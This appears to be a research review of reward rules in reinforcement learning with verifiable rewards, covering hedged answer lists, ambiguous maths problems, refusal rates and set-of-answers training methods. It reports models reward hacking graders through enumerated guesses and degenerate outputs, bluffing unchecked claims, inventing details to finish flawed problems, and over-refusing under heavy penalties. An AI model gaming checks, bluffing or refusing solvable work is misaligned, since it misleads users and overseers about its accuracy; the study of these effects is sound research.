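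Blocking one loophole may just lead the model to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had originally become dominant, the model exploited a different one, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The length penalty in *MaskSearch* had a similar effect, since it penalized padding but left enumeration available.

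### Does exposure apply to lists of guesses?

Lyu and colleagues studied degenerate responses such as "{" and "Thought process:", none of which was a list of answers. They treated any response with a non-empty box as an ordinary attempt, so a list inside one box could have fooled a judge without being counted as exploitation. Applying their account to hedges is an inference, although the formula for the advantage is the same whatever the response contains.

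An any-match rule accepts a list of candidates whenever one of them matches the key. With the probabilities used above, a pair of candidates passes 80% of the time. In their main runs, Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation at exposures as low as 1.92 rewarded responses per step. In a run of the same size, pairs would reach that level if they made up about 1% of responses. This threshold comes from one small model trained for 300 steps, so exploitation might appear at a lower exposure in a longer run.

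We don't know how often models hedge on hard mathematics problems before training. In the *SanSi* experiment, the grader labelled 0.0% of the untrained model's short factual answers as hedged. A model that hedges so rarely might train for a long time under an any-match rule without learning that lists are rewarded, while one that already tends to offer alternatives when unsure could learn this within a few steps.

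Difficulty should matter for lists too. Suppose one response in a group of eight passes by listing several candidates. The list's advantage is 2.5 if the other seven commit to wrong answers, but only 0.35 if six of them are right. Hard problems are also more likely to leave the model with several plausible candidates.

Longer lists could then replace short ones. In four of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the model first exploited a common pattern that the judge accepted less often than a rival pattern. In three of these runs, the rival had replaced it by step 300. Similarly, if a group were full of two-answer lists that pass 80% of the time, training would favour a three-answer list that always passes.

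Ambiguous problems can create the same pressure when the answer key follows an unusual reading. If the key to the round-table problem is 12, a response that gives all three counts with their conditions can earn as large an advantage under an any-match rule as a hedge on a hard problem. The rule would therefore reinforce responses that give an answer for each reading as well as hedges, most strongly on problems where single answers usually fail.

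A training team could estimate the risk before training by sampling the starting model on hard problems, counting the hedges and checking how many pass. Lyu and colleagues measured how often a model wrote each of their patterns on one set of problems. They used 4,000 samples, about 5% of the number of responses in a full training run.

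## What do models learn when only one answer counts?

A last-answer rule removes the reward for hedging on a clear problem. In the first section's example, four of the sixteen responses to the hard problem listed 41, 43 and 47, and an any-match rule gave each list an advantage of +1. If the checker marks only the last number, 47, and the key is 43, all four lists fail. Each then has an advantage of −0.58, while the twelve responses that gave one answer average +0.19. Listing other numbers before 43 would not improve the score, because 43 alone would also pass.

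### A group of responses to the round-table problem

On an ambiguous problem, the same rule rewards a model for guessing which reading the answer key follows. Suppose a model writes sixteen responses to the round-table problem. In three, it boxes a number for each reading, in the order 24, 120, 12. In two, it explains that numbered seats would give 120 but boxes only 24. In the other eleven, it boxes one number and mentions no other reading.

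The table gives each response's advantage under GRPO. The first two advantage columns use a plain last-answer rule, each with a different key. In the last column, the key is 24 and a response with several different boxed answers scores −0.5.

| Response | Number | Key is 24 | Key is 120 | Key is 24, with penalty on lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, no other reading mentioned | 6 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.96 |
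| 24 in the box, 120 explained before it | 2 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.96 |
| 120, no other reading mentioned | 4 | −1.00 | +1.73 | −0.66 |
| 12, no other reading mentioned | 1 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.66 |
| One box for each reading, 12 last | 3 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.47 |

The two responses that explain the other reading score the same as those that ignore it. If the key is 120, they fail even though they give 120 with the right condition. The three complete replies fail under either key because 12 comes last. With the penalty, they do worse than a response that silently picks the wrong reading.

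Over many such problems, the model learns the answer-key writers' conventions, which is useful if the wording or the subject points to one reading. But suppose the wording doesn't help, and the keys follow the three readings 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model that varied its answers in the same proportions would pass 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, while one that always answered 24 would pass 60%. Training therefore favours always answering 24. The trained model would do what Saparina and Lapata describe as implicitly committing to one interpretation, and its samples would no longer differ in a way that might reveal the ambiguity.

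### Refusals before and after training

Experiments on problems without a definite answer support part of this account. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems to make them unanswerable, for instance by removing a condition or making one vague or impossible. One question about subsets of {1, 2, …, 2015} became a question about subsets of "some positive integers". They called the collection Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM).

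They then trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 ordinary competition problems. Every prompt told the model to box "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, all four models did this less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. On the SUM test problems, no trained model refused more than 2% of the time.

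The reward explains this, because "I don't know" earned 0 on an ordinary problem, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right had a higher expected reward. The models were not very good at refusing before training, and training removed most of the little tendency they had to refuse.

In one problem, someone erases a number from a row of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original version the row starts at 1, and the erased number is 7. The altered version omits the starting number. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and boxed 37, which is correct for that length, but its solution never mentioned that the problem doesn't give the length.

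Shi and colleagues largely undid the damage by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding the models for refusing those. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 73% of the SUM test problems, up from 1% with ordinary training. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its data. The new training also lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K by 5 percentage points, and the three Qwen models' scores on a set of 40 AMC problems by 7 to 10 points.

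This evidence bears only indirectly on ambiguity. Shi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if its boxed answer was exactly "I don't know." A response that explained the missing condition and boxed a formula would have counted as a hallucination, and so would one that gave an answer for each reading. The SUM data also had errors. In a manual check, only about 87% of o3-mini's alterations had made the problem unanswerable as intended.

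### Do other studies find the same effect?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition in *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark that draws on 20 datasets. They count a model as abstaining if it refuses, states a caveat or answers only part of the question. As an example of when a model should abstain, they ask how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

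The clearest comparison uses *Tulu 3*, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that after the RLVR stage, the model was less likely to abstain when it should. RLVR wasn't the only cause of overconfidence, since abstention on questions with missing context had already fallen sharply during an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate example responses.

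They also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Both were trained on worked examples of reasoning rather than with RLVR, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of a single-answer reward. But it suggests that such examples can pass on a tendency to always answer from one model to another.

Two other papers describe a similar pattern. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper that draws on other people's experiments, uses the term "attempt inflation" for trained models' tendency to answer far more questions. DeepSeek-R1 declined far fewer questions than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, but its accuracy on the newly attempted questions was modest. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that a model trained with RLVR reported 85% to 100% confidence on all questions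 and datasets, whatever its real accuracy.

### Models can notice a flaw and still answer

A model that answers a flawed problem may have noticed the flaw. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave SUM problems to five open reasoning models. They prompted the models not to add assumptions and to box "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Even so, abstention rates ranged from 17% for the weakest model to 54% for the strongest. In one response, a model invented a $9.99 handling charge to finish the calculation.

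Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. Some models had run out of space before answering, and in more than half of those cases they correctly abstained at one of the interruptions. Models also did so in a notable share of the cases where they had finished with an invented answer. Because a model with many chances to say "I don't know" will sometimes say it by accident, the researchers also asked why the problem was unanswerable, and often got a correct explanation.

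They used these signs to build a method that monitors a model's internal activations and intervenes when they suggest the model has recognised a flaw. The weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. The models therefore largely had the ability to spot such flaws but didn't act on it. The study doesn't compare models before and after RLVR, so it can't show that a single-answer reward created this gap.

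*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar gap for ambiguous questions. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of these when asked to classify questions as ambiguous or clear, but they rarely asked for clarification when simply told to answer. Part of their success came from calling too many questions ambiguous, since most models were noticeably worse at recognising clear ones.

### Paying for an honest answer

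If a single-answer rule discourages "I don't know" and "this question is ambiguous" by giving them no reward, a designer could reward them, but the size of the reward matters a great deal. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied how a model chooses between a claim that is always rewarded and one that a program has to check.

In one task, a model reads a short Python program and decides whether it is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm by running the program. It can also answer CORRECT, which tests can never fully prove. The reward is r for a confirmed failing input and b for any answer of CORRECT. On a buggy program, answering CORRECT is therefore a bluff that always receives b. If the model's proposed inputs make the program fail with probability p, an honest attempt receives pr on average.

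In a GRPO group of n responses with k bluffs, the expected advantages are

bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b).

These formulas leave out the division by the standard deviation, as the experiments did. They predict that the model will stay honest if pr/b is above 1 and learn to bluff if it is below 1. Bottman and Oblomkov could measure p before training, so they could make this prediction in advance.

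They also derived a correction to account for bug-free programs. CORRECT is the right answer for these programs, and learning to give it makes the model more likely to give it on buggy programs too. Honesty rises at first only if pr/b exceeds 1 + κ, where κ measures this effect and p gives more weight to programs on which the model's answers still vary. The effect fades once the model answers consistently on the bug-free programs, so honesty can fall early in training and then recover.

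For a coding model with 3 billion parameters, p was 0.735 and b was 0.3. With r at 0.388, the average reward for an honest attempt was 0.285, only slightly less than for the bluff, yet the model stopped reporting bugs altogether within 20 steps. With r at 0.817, it still recognised 74% of buggy programs after 100 steps. With r at 1.225, it recognised 93%, but it also called more than half of the correct programs buggy.

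Across seven combinations of task and model, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. The model also stayed honest in some runs slightly below 1, because it got better at the task before bluffing took over. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same initial rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, the model stayed honest in five runs with the checker and in none with the lottery.

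The models hadn't simply lost the ability to tell true from false. On a logic task, a classifier fitted before training to the model's internal activations still separated true cases from false ones after the model had learned to bluff. All the models were small, and many of the results near the threshold come from a single run.

None of these tasks was ambiguous. Boxing 24 for the round-table problem also isn't quite the same kind of bluff, because the checker does compare the number with the key, but it doesn't check the implied claim that the problem has only one reading.

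Comparing expected rewards still helps predict what would happen if a model were rewarded for merely stating that a problem is ambiguous. Suppose the statement always earns a reward of b, and an answer that matches the key earns 1. If the model's usual answer, 24, matches the key 60% of the time, training favours the statement when b is above 0.6. But training then also favours the statement on every clear problem that the model solves less than 60% of the time, so rewarding the statement without checking it would teach the model to call hard problems ambiguous.

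Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar failure with "I don't know" on GSM8K problems. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even λ was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. When trained with a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model declined only 1% to 3% of held-out problems, but with four times the break-even penalty it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

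A moderate reward for "I don't know" can work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that it could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The right size for the reward depends on the model's accuracy, which changes during training.

### The case for marking a single answer

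The enumeration in *MaskSearch* and the near-total abstention on GSM8K show how badly the alternatives can fail, which is a good argument for keeping the rule simple. A short program can find the last answer and compare it with the key with very little compute, and a longer list doesn't improve the model's chances. People who ask a clear question usually want one answer, and requiring the model to commit to one rewards working out which candidate is right.

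The rule is also fair if the data are clean. When a problem has one reading and a correct key, an honest model has no reason to list several answers. By direct count, around 1% of problems in mathematics datasets are ambiguous, and builders can filter out many of those, so the rule should rarely penalise a model for a good response.

However, fair marks don't prevent the side effect that Shi and colleagues measured. They trained on ordinary competition problems, most of them presumably well posed, and refusals still fell. Filtering out ambiguous problems removes the unfair marks, but it also removes the chance for a model to learn that it is right to point out an ambiguity, even though users will still ask ambiguous questions.

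The results with 10% unanswerable problems suggest a compromise. Shi and colleagues kept the single-answer rule for ordinary problems and used a different rule only for problems they knew had no answer. A training team could likewise use a separate rule for ambiguous problems, but its answer key would need to list each problem's possible readings.

### Can a response mention other readings first?

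Most single-answer rules, including last-answer rules and the commit rule in SimpleQA Verified, allow a model to mention the answer to another interpretation as long as it commits to one final answer. In a seating problem, for example, a model can write that numbered seats would give 120, then box 24 as its final answer. A checker that compares all boxed answers would also accept this response, as long as 120 isn't boxed.

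Permission isn't an incentive, though. In the table above, responses that explained the other reading had the same advantage as those that didn't. More generally, if a share m of the responses with such an explanation pass, and a share q of the whole group pass, the explained responses have an average advantage of

(m − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

With q at 0.5, the average is +0.2 if m is 0.6 and −0.2 if m is 0.4. Training would therefore strengthen the habit if weighing the readings helped the model pick the one in the answer key, and weaken it if weighing them led the model to less common readings. A length penalty would also count against the explanation.

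A model may still consider several readings in its reasoning but leave them out of its reply. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their two models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, which stayed definite. The incentive could help explain this, since considering the readings can improve the choice of answer, while telling the user about them earns no extra reward.

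Final replies rarely contain such caveats. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its main subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Only 27 of those 471 answers stated an assumption or noted missing context. The error rate among answered questions was 39.1% for complete versions and 52.0% for incomplete ones, but the models' wording gave little warning. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, compared with 22.3% for complete ones.

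That study used factual questions, and its instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged caveats. It also didn't compare the models before and after RLVR, so it can't show whether training made caveats rarer. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would give a model ambiguous mathematics problems before and after training with a last-answer rule, and count how often its replies mention another reading.

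## What do models learn when they are asked for a set of answers?

A training team can ask for lists of answers instead of accepting or forbidding them. The team prompts the model to write several answers and rewards it for the quality of the whole set. Saparina and Lapata use this approach to get one answer for each reading of an ambiguous question. Puri and colleagues use it to get several candidates when the model is unsure or when more than one answer is right.

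### One answer for each reading

In Saparina and Lapata's method, IntentRL, the prompt contains a question and some context, such as a passage of text or a database layout. The model reasons about the ways to understand the question, then writes up to five interpretations, each with its answer. If the question is clear, it should write only one. It writes the interpretation-answer pairs one after another, so each new interpretation can take account of the earlier ones.

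The key lists the correct answers but not the interpretations behind them. This makes training data easier to collect, because people who understand a question differently can give different answers without explaining why. It also means the reward doesn't depend on whether a stated interpretation makes sense.

In one example, a user asks a database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the answer key contains two queries. Suppose the model writes three queries. Two apply the budget to both genres and differ only in wording, and the third looks for films that belong to both genres.

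The checker runs the queries and gives each comparison with the key a similarity of 1 if the results agree and 0 if they don't. It then matches the model's answers to the key's answers one to one, choosing the match with the highest total similarity. Because of this step, the two wordings of one query count only once. When the key has more than one answer, the reward is recall:

reward = total similarity of the matched answers / number of answers in the key = 1/2.

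If the model replaced the repeated query with one that applies the budget only to thrillers, the reward would rise to 2/2. The wrong third query does not lower the reward.

When the key has only one answer, the reward is precision:

reward = total similarity of the matched answers / number of answers given.

For a clear request, such as one for all films with a budget of 20 million, the right query earns 1/1 alone but 1/2 if the model adds a second, different query. The prompt doesn't specify which reward applies, so the model has to judge whether the question is ambiguous. For answers in ordinary language, similarity is measured with a word-level F1 score, which gives partial credit when only some of the words match.

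### Results on database queries and conversations

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model, separately on Ambrosia, a dataset of requests for database queries, and Abg-CoQA, a dataset of questions from conversations about a passage. They compared IntentRL with prompting alone and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. In the table, full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which the response included every answer in the key. All figures are percentages.

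| Dataset and method | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Full coverage, ambiguous | Recall, clear | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrosia, prompting | 22.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Ambrosia, fine-tuning | 68.5 | 75.6 | 58.8 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Ambrosia, IntentRL | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 88.7 | 74.7 |
| Abg-CoQA, prompting | 62.3 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 77.7 | 40.6 |
| Abg-CoQA, fine-tuning | 48.1 | 70.3 | 20.3 | 77.6 | 70.6 |
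| Abg-CoQA, IntentRL | 78.1 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 90.9 | 40.7 |

On Ambrosia, IntentRL found more of the valid answers than fine-tuning did, with no loss of precision. On Abg-CoQA it also found more, but its precision on clear questions was only 40.7%, against 70.6% for fine-tuning. The model kept adding readings the questions didn't have. 90.9% of its responses to clear questions included the right answer, but on average more than half of the answers in those responses were wrong. Its precision on clear questions was almost the same as with prompting alone, even though the reward on these questions was precision.

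The test sets are fairly small, with 131 ambiguous questions in Ambrosia and 123 in Abg-CoQA. The judge for Abg-CoQA was the same Qwen model that training started from. Saparina and Lapata compared it with a much larger judge and found that accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average.

Without training, larger models did not match IntentRL on Ambrosia. GPT-5.4 reached 16.0% full coverage at high reasoning effort, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters reached 18.3%. But IntentRL was trained on examples from Ambrosia, and its lead over the large Qwen model was much smaller on AmbiQT, a set of database questions it hadn't trained on. On AmbiQT, IntentRL reached 49.1% full coverage, against 38.2% for the large Qwen model and 9.1% for the fine-tuned model. The large Qwen model had higher precision than IntentRL, at 63.2% against 58.2%.

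Repeated sampling was no substitute for asking the model about possible readings. Saparina and Lapata asked the untrained small model for a single query and sampled it ten times. Together, the ten answers never covered every reading of an ambiguous Ambrosia request, and they covered every reading for 18.7% of ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions. This supports the earlier point that the spread of a model's answers reveals little about ambiguity.

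### Why the model adds readings to clear questions

The mix of training questions is part of the explanation. Only about 11% of the training questions in Abg-CoQA (741 of 6,468) are ambiguous, compared with 30% in Ambrosia. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous questions until there were three for every clear one.

Suppose a model has two candidate answers and assigns probability u to the question being ambiguous. The answer key contains both answers if the question is ambiguous and only the first if it is clear. Giving only the first answer earns 1/2 on an ambiguous question and 1 on a clear one, while giving both earns 1 on an ambiguous question and 1/2 on a clear one. Giving both therefore has the higher expected reward when u is above 1/2. A model that couldn't recognise ambiguity would do best to give one answer to every question in the original data and two to every question in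 the rebalanced data.

The results without rebalancing fit this account. On Abg-CoQA, precision on clear questions doubled to 82.1%, but full coverage of ambiguous questions fell from 61.0% to 15.5%. On Ambrosia, precision on clear questions rose from 74.7% to 81.7%, while full coverage fell from 74.1% to 9.2%. Saparina and Lapata attribute the drop in coverage to the strong and consistent reward from clear questions, which are easier and made up most of the data. They tried only one ratio, so a more even mix might balance precision and coverage better.

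Penalising extra answers controls the length of a list more directly. *A$^2$Search* trained a question-answering model with a reward based on the F1 score of its answers, and a parameter α set how heavily the reward penalised an imperfect score. With α at 0.8, the model ended up giving close to one answer per question. At 0.4 it gave a moderate number. With a very weak penalty, it quickly learned to list many answers so that at least one would match. More than half of the training questions had only one valid answer, which also encouraged short lists, so the best α for one dataset might not suit another.

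### Are the extra readings harmless?

Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, offering too many plausible readings is better than silently choosing one that may be wrong. This is persuasive when the request really is ambiguous. A user who sees both versions of the film query can pick the intended one. If they were given only one, they might not notice that it left out half the films they wanted.

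The argument is weaker for clear questions. If a question has only one reading, any other reading the model lists is false, and the user still has to work out which answer to trust. A hedge leaves the user with the same task, and a checker that compares only the answers with the key can't distinguish a hedge from a list of answers based on false readings.

The method's defence therefore depends on the quality of the stated readings, which Saparina and Lapata had people check. Three annotators reviewed 172 reading-answer pairs from 60 ambiguous questions, 30 from each dataset, and judged whether each reading supported or explained its answer. On average they accepted 90.0% of the pairs from Abg-CoQA and 91.7% from Ambrosia. All three agreed on more than 80% of the pairs in each set.

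This is a good result for a model that received no reward for its readings, but the check covered only ambiguous questions. The annotators also judged whether a reading fitted its answer, even if the answer was wrong. They didn't judge whether the question allowed that reading, so an invented reading could pass if the answer followed from it. The check therefore can't show whether the extra readings on clear questions were plausible.

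Another gap appears in a sample output for the film request, where the model wrote five pairs of readings and queries. Saparina and Lapata note that four of the pairs express the same intent, but their queries don't all do the same thing, because the model left out a pair of brackets. In the database language SQL, AND takes precedence over OR, so a query for "horror OR thriller AND budget = 20 million" returns every horror film, whatever its budget. The five queries together cover both answers in the key and should earn full recall, although none of the five stated readings says that the budget applies only to thrillers.

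Saparina and Lapata also trained a version that listed answers without stating any readings. On Abg-CoQA, its recall on ambiguous questions was about the same, at 78.9%, but its precision was lower, at 45.5% against 53.5% on ambiguous questions and 35.0% against 40.7% on clear ones. Having to write a reading may have discouraged some unsupported answers, though precision hardly changed on Ambrosia.

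### A fixed number of candidates

Puri and colleagues fix the number of answers instead of letting the model choose it. Their method, Multi-Answer RLVR, requires the model to give exactly K different candidates, each in its own numbered tags. The reward is the number of candidates that are in the answer key. If any two candidates are the same, the whole response earns zero.

When the key has only one value, at most one candidate can match it, so the reward is 1 if the list contains that value and 0 otherwise. This is the same as rewarding success within K tries, an objective called pass@K. With K at 3, the list "41, 43, 47" earns full marks on the hard problem, as it would under an any-match rule.

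The effect on training is different, though, because every valid response has the same number of answers. Suppose a model writes sixteen lists of three candidates for the hard problem, and twelve of them include 43. The mean reward is 0.75. Puri and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the successful lists have an advantage of +0.25 and the others −0.75. The update favours lists with better candidates. It can't favour listing several answers over giving one, because no response in the group gives only one.

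Requiring a fixed number of answers can force a model to pad its list. If three are required, a model that is certain of 43 must still add two numbers to which it assigns almost no probability, and a model solving x² = 4 must add a false solution to 2 and −2. The number of answers then doesn't indicate how uncertain the model is.

Puri and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, using Qwen3-8B with K set to 3. DDXPlus asks for possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, and each case can have several accepted answers. HotPotQA-Modified contains factual questions that have one answer each, but one or both of the relevant paragraphs are removed. MBPP contains short, clear programming tasks that allow many correct programs. They compared the method with ordinary RLVR, sampling the single-answer model three times to make a set.

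| Task | Training | Correct answers per set | First answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | Single answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| MBPP | Single answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| MBPP | Three answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

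For the single-answer models, "first answer" means one of the three samples, picked at random. The scale for correct answers per set doesn't seem to be the same across the three tasks, so the figures are only useful for comparing methods within the same task.

The HotPotQA-Modified results are closest to the hard problem, because each question has one right answer and the model lacks information. The model trained on sets listed the right answer 27% of the time but put it first only 19% of the time, which matches the single-answer model's accuracy. Training on sets therefore made the second and third guesses more useful without improving the first. When prompted for three answers, the single-answer model included the right one 23% of the time, so part of the gain was possible without the new reward.

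On DDXPlus, the first diagnosis was correct less often after training on sets. On MBPP, the first program was correct far more often, but there the three candidates are different programs for one clear task, and all of them can be right. Puri and colleagues list lower accuracy for the top answer as a limitation of their approach. Its clearest practical advantage is that it uses fewer tokens, because a single line of reasoning produces all three answers. On DDXPlus, the set took 57% as many tokens as three separate samples.

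Another version of the model was trained to attach a confidence to each candidate. Its reward subtracts the average squared difference between each candidate's confidence and its result, which is 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 if it isn't. When the model gives three guesses at one answer, the confidences should add up to the chance that one of the guesses is correct. On HotPotQA-Modified they tended to add up to 1, which greatly overstated that chance, since fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer.

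### Three slots and one best answer

A list of candidates is most useful when something can later pick the best one, for instance a program that runs tests. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) train models to produce such lists. The model fills three numbered slots with answers, and each answer receives several scores. If the answers are code, these can be a pass or fail on each test. The training algorithm draws random sets of weights for the scores, finds the best answer in the list under each set, and averages the weighted scores of those best answers.

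Suppose a task has two tests with random weights that always add up to 1. A program that passes only the first test earns 1/2 on average. Adding a program that passes only the second test raises the set's average reward to 3/4, because the set is scored by its better program under each weighting. Adding a copy of the first program instead would leave the reward at 1/2. A single program that passes both tests earns 1, so once the model has found one, adding other programs doesn't raise the reward.

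The parser limits each set to three answers by ignoring any after the third slot, and it scores an empty slot as zero. It removes duplicates during training but keeps them in evaluation. Removing duplicates can't change a reward based on the best answer in a set, but it matters for Multi-Answer RLVR, which uses the same parser and adds up the scores. Otherwise, repeating an answer could increase the reward.

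Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues scored the best answer among k candidates on a scale from 0 to 1. On MuSiQue, which requires facts from several paragraphs, their model's best answer among 30 candidates scored 0.832 on average, compared with 0.728 for a model trained with ordinary GRPO and 0.633 for Multi-Answer RLVR. With three candidates, their model scored only slightly higher than GRPO, at 0.742 compared with 0.711, and a method that trained single answers for best-of-k performance scored slightly higher still, at 0.757.

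These scores assume that a perfect selector picks the best candidate. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the GRPO model did better with one try, but the new method overtook it as the number of tries grew. The paper acknowledges this trade-off and recommends the method only for systems that search through candidates.

Training doesn't always improve the pool of candidates either. On a maze task, the best of 30 candidates scored 0.714 for the untrained model with a single-answer prompt, 0.593 after training with the new method, and 0.432 after GRPO. The trained models did better only when there were few candidates. Each method had one training run per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

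### Requested and unrequested lists

A requested list of answers can look identical to a hedge. When a user asks for three candidates, "41, 43, 47" is a correct response. The user knows that at least two of the numbers must be wrong and can plan for that, perhaps by testing each one. The same list is evasive when the user asks for the answer, because it leaves the user to make the choice that the model was asked to make.

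Asking for a set of answers also changes what a model can gain by adding more. The search agent in *MaskSearch* could raise its own reward by adding candidates, since others in the group gave fewer. Multi-Answer RLVR and Vector Policy Optimization prevent this by fixing the number of answers, and *A$^2$Search* penalizes each unhelpful addition. IntentRL lets the model give up to five answers and penalizes extras only on clear questions, so it leaves more room for unrequested answers than those three methods, but less than *MaskSearch*.

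A score for sets of answers should be labeled as one. A reader who learns that a model "answered 27%" of the HotPotQA-Modified questions would reasonably assume that it gave one answer to each, but the figure for single answers is 19%. Puri and colleagues report both. In a training run with an any-match rule, the checker records a list that contains a correct answer as an ordinary correct answer, so the reported accuracy can include set scores without identifying them.

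A model that has learned to write lists on request might also write them when nobody asks. Puri and colleagues prompted their single-answer models for several answers, but their comparisons don't include a model trained on sets and prompted for one answer.

### Would this carry over to mathematics?

None of these experiments trained a model on mathematics problems, which Saparina and Lapata leave to future work. They found that IntentRL left ordinary mathematical ability intact. The original model scored 92.2% on GSM8K, and the two trained versions scored 92.8% and 92.4%. Nearly all GSM8K problems have a single answer, so the scores don't measure whether the model would notice the three readings of the round-table problem.

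IntentRL was least successful on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with no passage to consult, where its F1 on ambiguous questions was only 13.6%, against 11.2% for fine-tuning. Saparina and Lapata explain that a model can find every reading and still score poorly because it doesn't know the facts. Similarly, a model that found all three readings of a hard mathematics problem but miscalculated two of the answers would have a recall of 1/3, the same as a model that noticed only one reading and solved it correctly.

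Vector Policy Optimization would lose its main advantage on such problems. Its reward for variety depends on having several scores for each answer, and a checker for a numerical answer usually gives only one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that with a single score the method becomes ordinary best-of-three training. If the answer key contains one number, any set of three guesses that includes it then earns full reward.

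## How can an honest set of answers be told from a hedge?

A checker that receives only numbers can't distinguish "24, 120, 12" from "41, 43, 47". The words around the numbers can provide other evidence, as can the model's response when someone changes the problem or the instructions.

### Four conditions on the response

Several answers are a fair response to an ambiguous problem if they meet four conditions:

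- the response ties each answer to a stated reading;
- the wording of the problem allows that reading;
- the answer follows from the reading;
- no two answers compete under the same reading.

The reply that gives 24, 120 and 12 with their conditions meets all four criteria. The reply "41, 43 or 47" doesn't state a reading, and the problem has only one, under which at most one of the three numbers can be correct. The solutions of x² = 4 also share a reading, but 2 and −2 don't compete because both are correct. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) similarly defines ambiguity as logical conflict among valid answers, whether or not a model's own answers vary.

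*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) lists real word problems that would justify two answers. In one, Kylie collects 25 shells on Monday, 5 more than Robert, and "2 times more" on Tuesday. The answer is 50 if the phrase means twice as many, and 75 if it means 25 plus twice that number. A response that gave both answers and the reading behind each would meet all four conditions. A third answer of 45, reached by doubling Robert's 20 shells and adding 5, would follow from neither reading.

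Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) formally define a valid reading in *What Is a Clarification?* They express each reading as a clarification, a rewritten question that must have exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. For example, "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has one answer if it specifies the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) or the 2016 film (Scarlett Johansson). A question about who voiced Mowgli in 1967 also has one answer, but it isn't a valid clarification because that answer is wrong for the question about the snake.

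This definition depends only on answers, not on what the questions mean. "How many hours are there in a day?" would count as a valid clarification of the round-table problem, because its one answer, 24, is also a correct answer to that problem. A judge therefore has to check each reading against the problem's wording.

### A far-fetched reading

A model could invent a reading to justify a second guess. Suppose a hard problem asks how many positive integers have some complicated property, which both 1 and 2 have. The model is unsure whether the answer is 43 or 41, and writes "43, or 41 if 'positive integer' means an integer greater than 2."

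If the correct count is 43, this response meets three of the four conditions. It states a reading for each number, excluding 1 and 2 does leave 41, and the two numbers don't conflict. It fails the fourth because nobody uses "positive integer" that way. If the correct count is 41, both of the model's claims are false, but an any-match checker still finds 41 and passes the response.

A similar response could be honest if the problem used the term "natural numbers" and 0 had the property. Some authors start the natural numbers at 0 and others at 1, so the wording would allow two counts. The two responses have the same form, and a reader can tell them apart only by knowing how mathematicians use the term.

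To catch invented readings, a judge could look at the problem and the proposed reading without seeing either answer, then decide whether a careful writer might have meant it. Alternatively, the model could list the possible readings before it starts solving the problem, when it has no second guess to justify. To detect ambiguity, Nahum and colleagues already have the model list readings without answering them, but they warn that it may generate spurious ones.

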